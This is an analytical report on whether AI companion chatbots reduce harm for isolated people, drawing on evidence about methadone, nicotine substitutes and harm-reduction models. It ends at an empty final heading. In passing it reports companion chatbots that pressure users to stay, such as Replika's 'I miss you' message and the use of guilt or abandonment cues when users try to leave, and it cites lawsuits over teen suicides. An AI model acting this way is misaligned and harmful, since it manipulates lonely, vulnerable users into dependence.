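# AI companions for isolated people: what the evidence on methadone, nicotine replacement and behavioural substitutes implies

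## What would an AI companion be a substitute for?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi sell chatbots for this purpose, with names, personalities and memories of earlier conversations. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the same way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention", and the term has the same broad sense here.

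Defenders of AI companions often concede that a chatbot is worse than a friend but argue that it is better than nobody. Similar arguments have a long history in medicine. Doctors prescribe methadone, a long-acting opioid, to people who depend on heroin, and smokers use nicotine patches or gum in place of cigarettes. Each substitute meets enough of the same want for a person to use it instead of the original. The policy behind such treatment is harm reduction, which means reducing the damage a behaviour does without requiring people to stop. Methadone patients usually remain dependent, meaning that stopping is hard and distressing, but dependence can exist with little other harm. The corresponding term for chatbots is emotional reliance, the habit of turning to an AI for comfort or to manage feelings. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive or when the AI is the only source of comfort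 left.

### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for companionship ranged from 4% to 35% in 2026, mostly because pollsters count different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February, 4% of adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that in May, 35% had tried a companion app, but 10% had done so only once and just 8% called themselves frequent users.

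The 27% of adult internet users reported in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) falls in between. The survey counted anyone who used a chatbot at least occasionally and had turned to one in the past six months for any of seven purposes, which included romantic chat and companionship when lonely but also amusement and advice on personal matters. Only 20% of this group had used a chatbot when feeling lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure.

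The narrow figures may be too low, because some people start using a chatbot for other reasons and end up using it for companionship. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but slightly more than half described their chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the chat sessions in transcripts donated by 244 of these users, more than 80% revolved around emotional and social support.

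British figures are similar to the broad American ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One in three had used AI for emotional support, company or social interaction, and nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily (eWeek, *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*, 2025).

Strong attachment is less common than use. Among the American companion users in the Elon survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, while 36% would not miss it at all. 59% would rather talk with friends and family, and 11% with the AI. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes a survey of Americans and Britons by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli that found a wider gap between use and attachment. Nearly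 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship, but under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate.

### Loneliness, isolation and the lesser evil

Loneliness is the felt gap between the human contact a person has and the contact they want. Social isolation is having few human contacts, whether or not the person minds. A student in a full dormitory can therefore be lonely without being isolated.

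The difference matters because most companion users do not seem to be isolated. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7% had used a companion, roughly four in five young companion users would still have such a friend. Companion users reported more loneliness than other respondents, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

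The lesser-evil argument is strongest for the minority who are both lonely and isolated. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) repeats the US Surgeon General's comparison that chronic loneliness shortens life as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. Some of these people cannot get more human contact soon, or at all, because they are housebound or bereaved, or have tried for years and failed. Advice to go out and meet people doesn't help them. An AI companion gives them part of what they want from company, at any hour and at a price most can afford. It may do this badly, and they may come to rely on it. But their life with the companion should be compared with the life they would lead without it, and if that life is worse, taking the companion away harms them.

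The psychologist Paul Bloom has come close to this position. In his New Yorker essay *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem* (2025), he wrote that companions can "make for better company than many real people do" and urged readers to consider what they could offer the lonely, as Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) recounts. But his defence is wary, and the essay also treats loneliness as a useful signal. Fair Observer's *Ceci N’Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real* (2026) states the central premise most plainly, that the alternative to a companion may be "no connection at all". Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, sides with people who need companions and have not found company by traditional means. Users make the case too. "We're lonely, not stupid," Sara Megan Kay told Axios. She calls her Replika chatbot her husband and spent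 years trying to get what she needed from the people around her.

In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Rose Guingrich, who studies cognitive psychology at Princeton, asks what alternatives heavy users have and how accessible those are. She calls for cheaper therapy and more in-person contact. The lack of alternatives is partly a policy choice, and an AI companion that seems the lesser evil today might not seem so in a town with a good day centre.

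Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people are worse off with it than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The lesser-evil argument applies only to the first comparison. A lonely man may be better off with a chatbot that makes him feel guilty for logging off than with no chatbot, but the company may still have harmed him, because it could have sold him one that didn't do this.

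A small blog, Future Humanism, explicitly applies harm reduction to AI companions. No one appears to have published a comparison with methadone or nicotine patches, so the one here is this report's own, based on the defenders' argument and the record of those treatments. The closest analogy in the research literature weakens the defenders' case. Knox and colleagues warn about designs that serve a user's momentary wishes at the expense of their considered ones, and give the example of handing a cigarette to a person who wants one now "but also wants to stop smoking", which would make the companion comparable to the cigarette rather than the patch.

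### Junk food and painkillers

Some critics compare AI companionship to snack food. Yutong Zhang, one of the researchers behind the Character.AI survey, calls it a "social snack", and Stanford's account of the work calls it "junk food", an appealing quick fix that lacks what long-term well-being requires. Some users make similar comparisons. In Data & Society's *Social Snacks*, a man named Trevor, who created a chatbot because he lacked the real relationship he was seeking, calls it a "diet" girlfriend.

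The comparison of AI companions to junk food contains two claims, that companions don't meet people's need for company and that they reduce the desire to spend time with other people. Zhang and colleagues found that intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small offline networks, most strongly when companionship was the main motive. This correlation is consistent with both claims, but also with the possibility that people who already feel bad and have few friends use companions more, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

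Gill (2025), in *Synthetic companions, real risks*, prefers to call companions "digital painkillers". Gill, a behavioural scientist writing about boys and young men, accepts that the relief is real but worries that it brings dependence and delays learning to cope. Gill thinks the evidence is best for short, structured support, and says a companion should act like a spotter in a gym, who steps in when the lifter struggles and then steps back. Gill also argues that the benefits and risks fall on the same vulnerable people. If so, no simple screening rule can separate those who would benefit from those who would be harmed.

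In practice, these comparisons differ mainly in how long use should last. A doctor may keep a patient on methadone for years if stopping would be worse. A course of painkillers should normally have an end. The usual advice on junk food is to eat less of it. The American public leans towards the critics of AI companions. In a Pew survey of June 2026, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help (*Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

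### Three kinds of replacement

"Substitute" can describe three quite different changes in a person's life, and the lesser-evil argument tends to run them together.

A companion can take the place of missing human contact. One respondent to the Elon survey, living "a very isolated life" because of health conditions, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." This person lacks human company, which is good for people, and the harm comes from its absence.

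A lower-risk AI companion can replace a higher-risk one for somebody who is already dependent. Some companions pressure users to keep using them. Law researcher Claire Boine told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that within two minutes of downloading Replika she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" Data & Society describes companions that use guilt or cues of abandonment when people try to leave. A teenager who spends every evening with such a chatbot could move to one that has a daily time limit and doesn't plead with users to stay. Character.AI made a rougher change of this kind when it capped use by under-18s at two hours a day before ending their open-ended chats. Young users filled forums with grief at losing "the only 'person' who listens", as Psychiatric Times quotes them. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can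 be meaningful’* reports that Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026 forbid AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction" and require safety evaluations of companion chatbots. If the rules work, people who already use those chatbots will in effect swap a riskier product for a safer one.

People or other activities can also replace the companion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who tried to give up chatbots, one of whom deleted the app and "replaced AI with gratifying relationships". Among those who tried making real connections, all four who had been hooked on a chatbot as a companion found that it helped, while all three who had been hooked on escapist role-play found that it did not. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a good replacement depends on what the person was getting from the chatbot.

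Methadone replaces a drug the patient is already taking, so it is most like a safer chatbot for a teenager who already spends every evening with a riskier one. For the respondent isolated by illness, a closer medical parallel would be giving methadone to someone in pain who has never taken heroin. Doctors do prescribe opioids for pain, often rightly, but they justify it by the relief, and the patient takes on a new risk of dependence. Gill's painkiller comparison fits this case. For someone giving up chatbots altogether, the companion is comparable to the heroin. The evidence on methadone therefore applies most directly to replacing one chatbot with another, which few people discuss, and only loosely to the use that Bloom and Kay defend.

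A defender could reply that lonely people usually have habits a companion could replace. Six in ten of the young people in Gallup's survey said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. If a companion replaced hours of scrolling or drinking, the comparison with methadone would be somewhat stronger, but the defender would still have to show that the old habit was more harmful than the companion and that people did less of it. In the same survey, young people who scrolled to cope with loneliness found it about as helpful as others found time spent with people.

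### Four outcomes to keep apart

A companion could improve one part of a person's life and damage another, so calling it simply "helpful" or "harmful" would leave out some of its effects. Current distress is the easiest outcome to observe. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking with an AI, and 16% said they felt worse.

Over later months, however, a companion can reduce users' contact with other people simply by taking up their evenings, even if it never discourages that contact. Only 6% in the same survey said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. The Stanford researchers worry that people with few friends will turn to a chatbot, see others less, feel lonelier and then turn to it more. The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats both this loss of contact and dependency-like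 use as documented in some groups of users, but with no estimate yet of how much of either companions cause across a population.

Dependence should be measured separately from wellbeing, because someone can be dependent and otherwise well, as a stable methadone patient may be. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* lists possible signs of addiction to AI, including loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm, and distinguishes them from grief at losing a source of support. An observer could easily confuse the two. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user called Mike said he felt he was "losing the love of my life". People say similar things after a death or a divorce, so his remark alone doesn't show that he was addicted.

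Rare, severe harms are the hardest to study. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager in Florida, died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In January 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits by families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm after using the app. Lawsuits do not establish how often chatbots cause deaths, and the usual experiments cannot either. In Guingrich's trial, a few dozen people used a companion for three weeks. A study of that size can detect an increase in self-esteem, but it would almost certainly miss a harm that affected one user in ten thousand, which would still mean thousands of people among the tens of millions who use companion apps every month.

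## When does a safer substitute lower total harm?

A substitute can be safer than what it replaces and still increase harm overall. Some people who would otherwise have quit may settle for the substitute, as critics of methadone allege, and others who never had the problem may start using it. Drug policy researchers therefore estimate total harm, which is the harm to everyone affected, including people who would have used nothing if the substitute did not exist.

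### Users, use and harm per use

The psychologist Robert MacCoun's *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) distinguishes three ways to limit the damage from drugs and other risky behaviour. A government can discourage people from the behaviour altogether, encourage them to do it less, or make it less damaging when they do it. A decade later MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, combined the three in a formula:

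Total harm = number of users × use per person × harm per unit of use

Total harm is the number of people who take a drug, multiplied by the average amount each takes and the harm per dose, added up over every type of harm, including harm to people who don't use the drug. A drug that does half the damage per dose therefore leaves total harm unchanged if twice as many people take it, or if the same people take twice as much.

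Making each dose less harmful can itself increase use. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's 2001 report on tobacco, explains that when a behaviour becomes less dangerous, more people may start, fewer may stop, and more of those who stopped may relapse. The size of this effect varies, and the chapter's best-studied example is car safety. In 1975 Peltzman concluded that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel the benefit. Later research found that they do speed more, but that deaths still fall. Chirinko and Harper credited airbags with cutting road deaths by 14% to 26%, although more pedestrians and cyclists died. With AI companions, the comparable harm to others would fall on friends and relatives who see less of the user.

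Averages can also mislead, because the harm from a drug falls mainly on the small minority of users who take a lot of it. MacCoun and Martin cite this as one reason harm from cocaine stayed high in the United States while the number of users fell. An AI companion that was harmless for most people could still do a lot of total harm if the few who talked to it for many hours a day fared badly.

In tobacco research, the risk/use equilibrium is the point at which extra use exactly cancels the fall in risk. If a product carries a fraction *x* of the risk of smoking, each smoker who switches to it removes 1 − *x* of a smoker's risk, and each new user who would otherwise have used nothing adds *x*, so it takes (1 − *x*)/*x* new users to cancel the benefit from one switcher. Phillips (2009), in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*, applies this to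 smokeless tobacco and other low-risk nicotine products. It would take 99 new users to cancel one switcher at 1% of the risk of smoking, 19 at 5%, and one at 50%.

Phillips, who advocates harm reduction for smokers, also criticises health bodies that accept a safer product only if it does not increase the number of users. Phillips points out that the same condition would rule out condoms and lifeguards. This seems right, because more use does not in itself mean more harm. But the argument is only as strong as the estimate of *x*. When the substitute is only slightly safer, the argument is little help in judging recruitment, which is uptake by people who never had the original problem. In tobacco, the most disputed recruits are teenagers who vape but would never have smoked.

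### Substitutes and complements

Economists use prices to test whether people treat one product as a replacement for another. Two goods are substitutes if people buy more of one when the other's price rises, as with butter and margarine, and complements if they buy less, as with printers and ink. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in purchases of one good divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. It is positive for substitutes, negative for complements, and close to zero for unrelated goods.

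*Estimating cross-price elasticity of e-cigarettes using a simulated demand procedure* (2014) describes an experiment with 210 smokers in New Zealand. They tried an e-cigarette and then stated how many cigarettes and e-cigarettes they would buy if cigarettes cost half the current price, the current price or double, while the price of e-cigarettes stayed the same. The cross-price elasticity was 0.16, meaning that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes would increase purchases of e-cigarettes by about 1.6%, which makes e-cigarettes a partial substitute. At current prices, having e-cigarettes available reduced the smokers' stated demand for cigarettes by 42.8%. But it also reduced the share who said they would quit if cigarettes cost double, from 50.2% to 30.0%.

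Substitution does not always work in both directions. Petry and Bickel (1998), in *A Behavioral Economic Analysis of Polydrug Abuse in Heroin Addicts*, had heroin users make simulated drug purchases at varying prices. They bought more Valium and cocaine when heroin became more expensive, but did not buy more heroin when Valium did. Jofre-Bonet and Petry (2008), in *Trading apples for oranges?*, also used experiments with heroin users but classed cocaine as a complement to heroin rather than a substitute. We therefore can't safely assume that two things are substitutes because they seem to meet the same want.

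Using an AI companion mostly takes time and effort rather than money, but the more important difference from methadone is in what it may replace. Doctors want methadone to replace heroin because heroin does the harm. Human company is good for people, so a companion that replaces it does harm in that respect. This is displacement, the use of a substitute in place of something better. It would be preferable for a companion to complement human company, for instance by letting users rehearse a difficult conversation that they then have with a person.

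Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, model what happens when a less harmful but still addictive product comes on the market. In their model, using either product builds up an "addictive stock" that makes further use more attractive. If the new product is mildly addictive, people who use the original cut down and their health improves. If it is moderately addictive, they still cut down on the original, but they use so much of the new product that their health gets worse. If it is highly addictive, they use more of the original as well. The boundaries between these levels depend on how well the new product replaces the original, so a closer substitute can be more addictive before it does harm. For people who used neither product before, taking up the new one can only worsen their health.

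The model applies best to a teenager who swaps a manipulative companion for a gentler one. The gentler chatbot might satisfy the teenager's wish to confide in something, but it might also keep the habit going and so keep the old chatbot appealing. Cawley and Dragone can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger for a given product. For vaping, they use evidence from taxes. People smoke more when taxes make vaping more expensive, which suggests that vaping is not highly addictive in their sense.

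### A break-even rule for companions

An isolated person has some chance of finding human company again, with or without a companion. A fair comparison has to include both chances. Let

- *u* be the harm of a year of isolation,
- *r* the harm of a year after the person has rebuilt human contact,
- *c* the harm of a year with a companion as the main contact,
- *p* the share of isolated people who would rebuild contact without a companion, and
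- *q* the share who would do so with one.

Without a companion, the average harm per person is *b* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*u*. With a companion, it is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*c*. If *c* is greater than *r*, meaning that human contact is better than a companion, then adoption lowers harm only if

*q* > (*c* − *b*)/(*c* − *r*)

As an invented example, let *u* = 10, *r* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, so *b* = 0.6 + 8 = 8.6. If *c* = 7, the companion lowers harm for the year even if none of its users rebuild contact. If *c* = 9, it lowers harm only if *q* is above 0.4/6, or about 0.067. In that case, the companion could prevent almost two-thirds of the recoveries that would otherwise have happened and still lower total harm slightly, because it makes the year a little better for the 80% who would have stayed isolated anyway.

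Equivalently, adoption lowers harm if (1 − *p*)(*u* − *c*) is greater than (*p* − *q*)(*c* − *r*). The left side is the harm avoided among people who would have stayed isolated, and the right side is the harm added when the companion prevents recoveries. For a housebound person with no prospect of more company, *p* is 0, so any companion with *c* below *u* helps. For a student who has just moved to a new city, *p* might be 0.6. Then *b* is 5.8, and the companion with *c* = 7 helps only if *q* is above 0.3.

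The New Zealand smokers' answers can stand in for *p* and *q* in a similar calculation, with *p* at 0.502 and *q* at 0.300 at the doubled price. Suppose that people who keep smoking suffer 100 units of harm each and people who quit suffer none. E-cigarettes would then lower total harm only if they replaced enough cigarettes to cut the average harm among the 70% who did not quit to below about 71 units.

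Recruitment can cancel the benefit to isolated people. With *c* = 9 and *q* = 0.15, the average harm with a companion is 8.1, a reduction of 0.5 per person. If 600 isolated people adopt it, total harm falls by 300 units. But suppose 300 people who were not isolated also adopt it, see less of their friends, and go from 3 units of harm to 4. They add 300 units, which cancels the reduction. Each recruit offsets the benefit to two isolated users, whereas in Phillips's calculation it took 99 recruits to offset the benefit from one switcher.

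Companions could attract many people who are not isolated. In Gallup's survey of young people, roughly 80% or more of companion users had a strong in-person friendship. If there were four non-isolated users for every isolated one, an extra 0.125 units of harm to each of the four would cancel the 0.5-unit reduction for the isolated user. If companions do non-isolated users no harm, or some good, there is no added harm to offset the reduction.

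### Lost recovery over several years

A one-year calculation makes the companion look better than it would over several years, because people who make friends this year will mostly still have them next year. Suppose that the same share of those still isolated rebuild contact each year, and that nobody loses it again. Without a companion, that share is 20%, so about a third are still isolated after five years. With the invented numbers used above, the average harm per person is as follows.

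| Year | No companion | Companion with *c* = 7, *q* = 0 | Companion with *c* = 9, *q* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.60 | 7.00 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 7.48 | 7.00 | 7.34 |
| 3 | 6.58 | 7.00 | 6.68 |
| 4 | 5.87 | 7.00 | 6.13 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 7.00 | 5.66 |
| Total | 33.82 | 35.00 | 33.91 |

Both companions lower harm in the first two years and raise it from the third. By the end of the fifth year, both have raised total harm, though the companion with *c* = 9 has done so only slightly. With no limit on the number of years, the companion with *c* = 7 lowers total harm only if *q* is above 0.125, and the one with *c* = 9 only if *q* is above about 0.176.

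A companion does better than in the table if people often lose their new friends, or if those who stay isolated for a year rarely recover later. It does worse if years of talking to a chatbot make people less able or less willing to seek company, because *q* then falls over time.

The harm from a lost recovery also depends on how much worse the substitute is than recovery (the gap between *c* and *r*). With nicotine this gap may be tiny. Phillips calculates how long a smoker could keep smoking before quitting completely and still be safer than if they had switched immediately to low-risk nicotine for life. If the substitute carries 1% of the risk and the smoker has about 9,000 days of smoking ahead, Phillips's answer is about one month for someone who would otherwise die of smoking. For smokers in general, the same assumptions give about three months (1% of 9,000 days is 90 days). In either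 case, a smoker who switches loses very little by never quitting nicotine. The same argument would apply to AI companions only if they were nearly as good as friends, and most defenders of companions concede that they are not.

Early results can also make a substitute look worse than it is. In some of Cawley and Dragone's simulations, people at first use more of both products and only later give up the original. A short study of AI companions could therefore overstate or understate their harm, but it will tend to understate it if the main long-term harm is that companions keep people from recovering from isolation.

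### What researchers could measure

A randomised trial could measure *p* and *q*. Researchers would recruit isolated people who are willing to use a companion, give one to half of them, and follow everyone for at least a year. *p* is the share who rebuild contact in the group without a companion, and *q* is the share in the group with one. Comparing average harm in the two groups would show whether the companion helped over that period, even without separate estimates of *u*, *c* and *r*. Comparing users with non-users in the general population would not be enough, because lonelier people are probably more likely to seek out a companion.

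Such a trial would need about 900 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in recovery from 20% to 15%, by the usual statistical standard. It would be easier to study how many non-isolated people take up companions, since surveys could ask users how much company they had before they started. But finding out whether companions harm those users would require another trial.

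Some of the disagreement is about values and would remain even with perfect data. Somebody has to decide how many lonely evenings are as bad as one suicide, and which mistakes to risk. *Principles of Harm Reduction* recommends worrying more about accepting a tobacco product that turns out not to reduce harm than about rejecting one that would have. This caution makes sense where people can quit tobacco instead. It is less convincing for a person who has no other company, because wrongly refusing them an AI companion leaves them alone.

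### Dependence and autonomy

One objection is that this accounting leaves out autonomy. If dependence counts only through the other harms it causes, then a man who can't get through an evening without his chatbot scores the same as one who could stop tomorrow, as long as both feel fine. Yet the dependent man has less control over his life, and he is vulnerable if the company raises the price, changes the chatbot's personality or shuts it down.

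MacCoun and Martin repeat an earlier thought experiment that helps separate this objection from others. Rhapsodol is an imaginary drug that gives half an hour of pleasant visions and love for all living creatures, works only once a day, and has no lasting effects. People who would still ban it probably object to drugs for reasons other than their consequences. If Rhapsodol were also very hard to give up, some people who would have allowed the original version would hesitate, although the only difference is that users are less free to stop.

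The most direct reply is to count the loss of freedom as a harm. *Principles of Harm Reduction* does this by listing "addiction itself" among the harms to add up, alongside illness and death. In the invented example, if dependence adds 2 units to the companion with *c* = 7, *c* becomes 9, and the companion no longer helps regardless of recovery. We can still compare total harms this way, but the 2 is a judgement about how much freedom matters. People who have been dependent on a chatbot and then stopped may be best placed to make that judgement, since they have experienced both conditions.

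Autonomy is also a reason to offer the substitute. Phillips argues that people have a right to accurate information about lower-risk options, even if some of them then choose a product they would otherwise have avoided. Phillips also infers that anyone who makes this choice must be better off overall, which is harder to accept when the product is addictive. Cawley and Dragone extend their model to include people for whom resisting temptation takes effort, and show that such people may want taxes or restrictions that help them act on their long-term preferences. A lonely person might likewise want an AI companion that limits its own use, for example by switching off at midnight.

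## Did methadone lower harm, and did it prolong drug use?

People on methadone die at about a third of the rate of people who have left it, and they use less heroin than people who get no substitute. Some of the gap in deaths may reflect who stays and who leaves, but the treatment probably causes much of it. It is harder to tell whether methadone keeps people injecting for longer. Two analyses of the same patients in Edinburgh seem to give opposite answers, for a reason that also affects research on AI companions.

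### How the substitutes work

Opioid substitution treatment means prescribing methadone, buprenorphine or a similar drug in place of heroin or other illicit opioids. Heroin acts quickly and wears off within hours, so a dependent person typically needs it three or four times a day to avoid withdrawal. Methadone acts on the same receptors in the brain, but patients usually swallow it, so it takes effect slowly and gives little of heroin's rush. Mattick, Breen and colleagues (2009) explain in *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy for opioid dependence* that one dose lasts about 24 hours. Regular doses also maintain the patient's tolerance, so the body responds less to a given amount of opioid. A patient on a steady dose feels little intoxication, craves heroin less, and gets less pleasure from any heroin they still use.

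Opioids usually kill by slowing breathing. Methadone slows it more as the dose rises, but buprenorphine activates the same receptors only partially, so beyond a certain dose, taking more slows breathing little further.

Methadone was introduced as a painkiller in the 1940s. In New York in the 1960s, as heroin use rose, the researchers Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander tried several opioids on heroin-dependent patients and judged methadone the most suitable. They believed that years of heroin use caused a permanent metabolic deficiency in the nervous system, which only regular opioids could correct. If they were right, stopping treatment on a set date would make as little sense as stopping a diabetic's insulin. Their theory inspired maintenance, which means continuing the substitute with no planned end. Doctors can use this approach without accepting the theory.

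### Maintenance or a planned end

The main alternative was detoxification, in which doctors help a patient through withdrawal and aim to end all opioid use. Doctors often use methadone for this too, but they taper the dose to zero on a schedule.

*Methadone maintenance vs 180-day psychosocially enriched detoxification for treatment of opioid dependence* (Sees and colleagues, 2000) randomly assigned 179 opioid-dependent adults to one of the two treatments. One group stayed on methadone and had two hours of therapy a week for the first six months. The other had a stable dose for 120 days and then a 60-day taper, according to Relias Media's *Maintenance Methadone Better than Quick Detox with Prolonged Psychosocial Activities*. The taper group also got more support besides medication, with three hours of therapy a week, 14 education sessions, and six months of aftercare without methadone.

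The extra help did not make up for the loss of the drug. Half of the taper group had left by day 174, around the time the methadone ran out, although they could have stayed for the aftercare. The median stay in the maintenance group was 438.5 days. Maintenance patients also used less heroin and took fewer drug-related HIV risks. NIDA, the US government's drug research institute, reported that 77 of the 91 maintenance patients were still in the study after a year, compared with 57 of the 88 taper patients. About a third of the taper group was therefore missing from the later results. If the missing patients had mostly gone back to heroin, the true difference in heroin use was larger than the results show.

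Maintenance had little other benefit. At least half of each group still used heroin in any given month, though on far fewer days than before. The groups did not differ in employment, family functioning or drinking. A substitute can therefore reduce drug use without improving the rest of a person's life. This limitation matters more for AI companions, because an isolated person's problem is the lack of relationships with other people.

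Other trials also found less heroin use among methadone patients. Mattick and colleagues pooled 11 randomised trials, with 1,969 participants in total, that compared methadone maintenance with a placebo, detoxification, a waiting list or another approach without a substitute. In the four newer trials that measured retention, about 68% of methadone patients stayed in treatment, against 15% of the others. Tests of urine or hair found signs of heroin in about 46% of methadone patients and 70% of the others.

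The trials could not show whether methadone saves lives. The four that recorded deaths had 576 participants in total. The best estimate was that methadone halved the death rate, but the plausible range ran from a 90% reduction to more than a doubling.

### Deaths in and out of treatment

Evidence on deaths comes mainly from cohort studies, which follow large numbers of patients without assigning their treatment. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 cohorts, covering 122,885 people who took methadone and 15,831 who took buprenorphine. It measured deaths per 1,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year).

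| Period | Methadone | Buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|
| All time in treatment | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| All time out of treatment | 36.1 | 9.5 |
| First four weeks in treatment | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Rest of time in treatment | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| First four weeks after leaving | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Later time out of treatment | 13.5 | 10.9 |

The last four rows come from fewer cohorts than the first two, so they do not average to the overall rates. The gap was widest for overdoses, which killed 2.6 methadone patients per 1,000 person-years in treatment and 12.7 out of it.

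Methadone probably causes some of the early deaths. The body clears it slowly, so daily doses build up and can exceed the patient's tolerance before the doctor has found the right dose. Some patients also keep using heroin at first, which adds to the risk. Sordo and colleagues estimate that the death rate fell from 37.4 to 6.4 per 1,000 person-years over the first four weeks. There was no such early peak in deaths with buprenorphine.

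The deaths just after leaving treatment have a different cause, the loss of tolerance. Within weeks, an amount of heroin that a person once handled easily can kill. Hospital admissions in England follow the same pattern as deaths. Domzaridou, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment*, studied 20,898 patients of general practices. Admissions for non-fatal overdose were 5.6 times as frequent in the first four weeks of treatment as during settled treatment, and 13.4 times as frequent in the four weeks after leaving. Losing an AI companion can be distressing, but it doesn't cause a comparable loss of physical tolerance.

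Since both starting and stopping methadone are dangerous, a short course could do more harm than none. The table allows a rough estimate of how long treatment must last to lower the overall risk of death. Suppose a person who stayed out of treatment would face the long-run rate of 13.5. With treatment, the rate is 2.1 lower during the first four weeks, 7.7 lower during later weeks, and 18.6 higher during the four weeks after leaving. To offset the added risk after leaving, the person needs (4 × 18.6 − 4 × 2.1)/7.7, or about 8.6, weeks of treatment beyond the first four, which makes about three months in total.

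This estimate is probably too long for many patients, because people often seek treatment when their drug use is at its worst. If their death rate without treatment were above about 22 per 1,000 person-years, even four weeks of methadone would lower their risk of dying. Sordo and colleagues call for research on the minimum useful length of treatment.

The threefold difference in death rates may not all be due to methadone. A patient whose life is falling apart may miss appointments, lose his place and then die for reasons that methadone would not have changed. In five of the methadone cohorts, researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and severity of drug use. The ratio stayed the same in two and grew by 15.5% to 35.5% in the other three, which is reassuring. But researchers mostly measured these differences when treatment began, so the adjustment misses whatever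 went wrong shortly before a patient left. The best reason to think that treatment saves lives is that other evidence supports this: trials show that methadone reduces heroin use, and deaths peak when tolerance is falling. The size of the benefit is less certain.

### Treatment since fentanyl

Most of this evidence predates fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin that has spread through the illicit supply in North America. *Opioid Agonist Treatment and Risk of Mortality* (Pearce, 2020) found that before fentanyl arrived in British Columbia, people off treatment were 2.1 times as likely to die as people on it, and by the end of the study period they were 3.4 times as likely. The value of a substitute depends on what people would use without it, and in this case illicit opioids had become more dangerous.

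Patients have also been leaving treatment sooner. *Retention of patients in opioid substitution treatment* (O’Connor, Cousins and colleagues, 2020) found that, in studies from 2001 to 2019, typically about 57% of patients were still in treatment after a year and 38% after three years. *Duration of Methadone and Buprenorphine-Naloxone Treatment* (Kleinman and Kurdyak, 2025) examined the records of 72,717 people starting treatment in Ontario and found that the median course of methadone fell from 193 days in 2014–2016 to 86 days in 2020–2022. These courses look short partly because the study counted five missed days as stopping. When it required 14 missed days, the medians were 370 and 152 days, still a fall of more than half. Doctors and patients report that the usual doses do less to relieve withdrawal and craving in people who use fentanyl, which may explain the change.

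Treatment is even shorter among people who have recently overdosed. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (Kleinman, Larney and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,882 people in Ontario who started one of the two treatments within a year of going to an emergency department with an overdose. The study matched each person who started methadone with a similar person who started buprenorphine-naloxone, which combines buprenorphine with a drug that discourages injecting it. Within a year, 5.6% of the methadone group and 7.1% of the buprenorphine-naloxone group had died.

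Yet methadone was no safer than buprenorphine while people were taking it. During the first course of treatment, 180 people on methadone overdosed, against 101 on buprenorphine, and deaths were almost equal, at 26 and 24. The other 325 deaths came after the first course had ended or the patient had switched drugs. Methadone patients stayed in treatment longer, for a median of 25 days against 16, which may explain some of their advantage. Among people who had taken neither drug in the previous three years, the two groups died at the same rate. The study had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much either drug helped.

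The modelling study *Population-Level Health Benefits and Harms Associated With Buprenorphine/Naloxone vs Methadone* estimates that treating everyone with buprenorphine-naloxone would result in about 1,600 fewer years of life over ten years than treating everyone with methadone, or 1.6% of the total. Buprenorphine-naloxone, though the safer drug, can therefore save fewer lives if patients stop taking it sooner. Similarly, a teenager might try a gentler AI companion with a time limit, find it dull, and go back to a manipulative one.

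### Did treatment keep people injecting?

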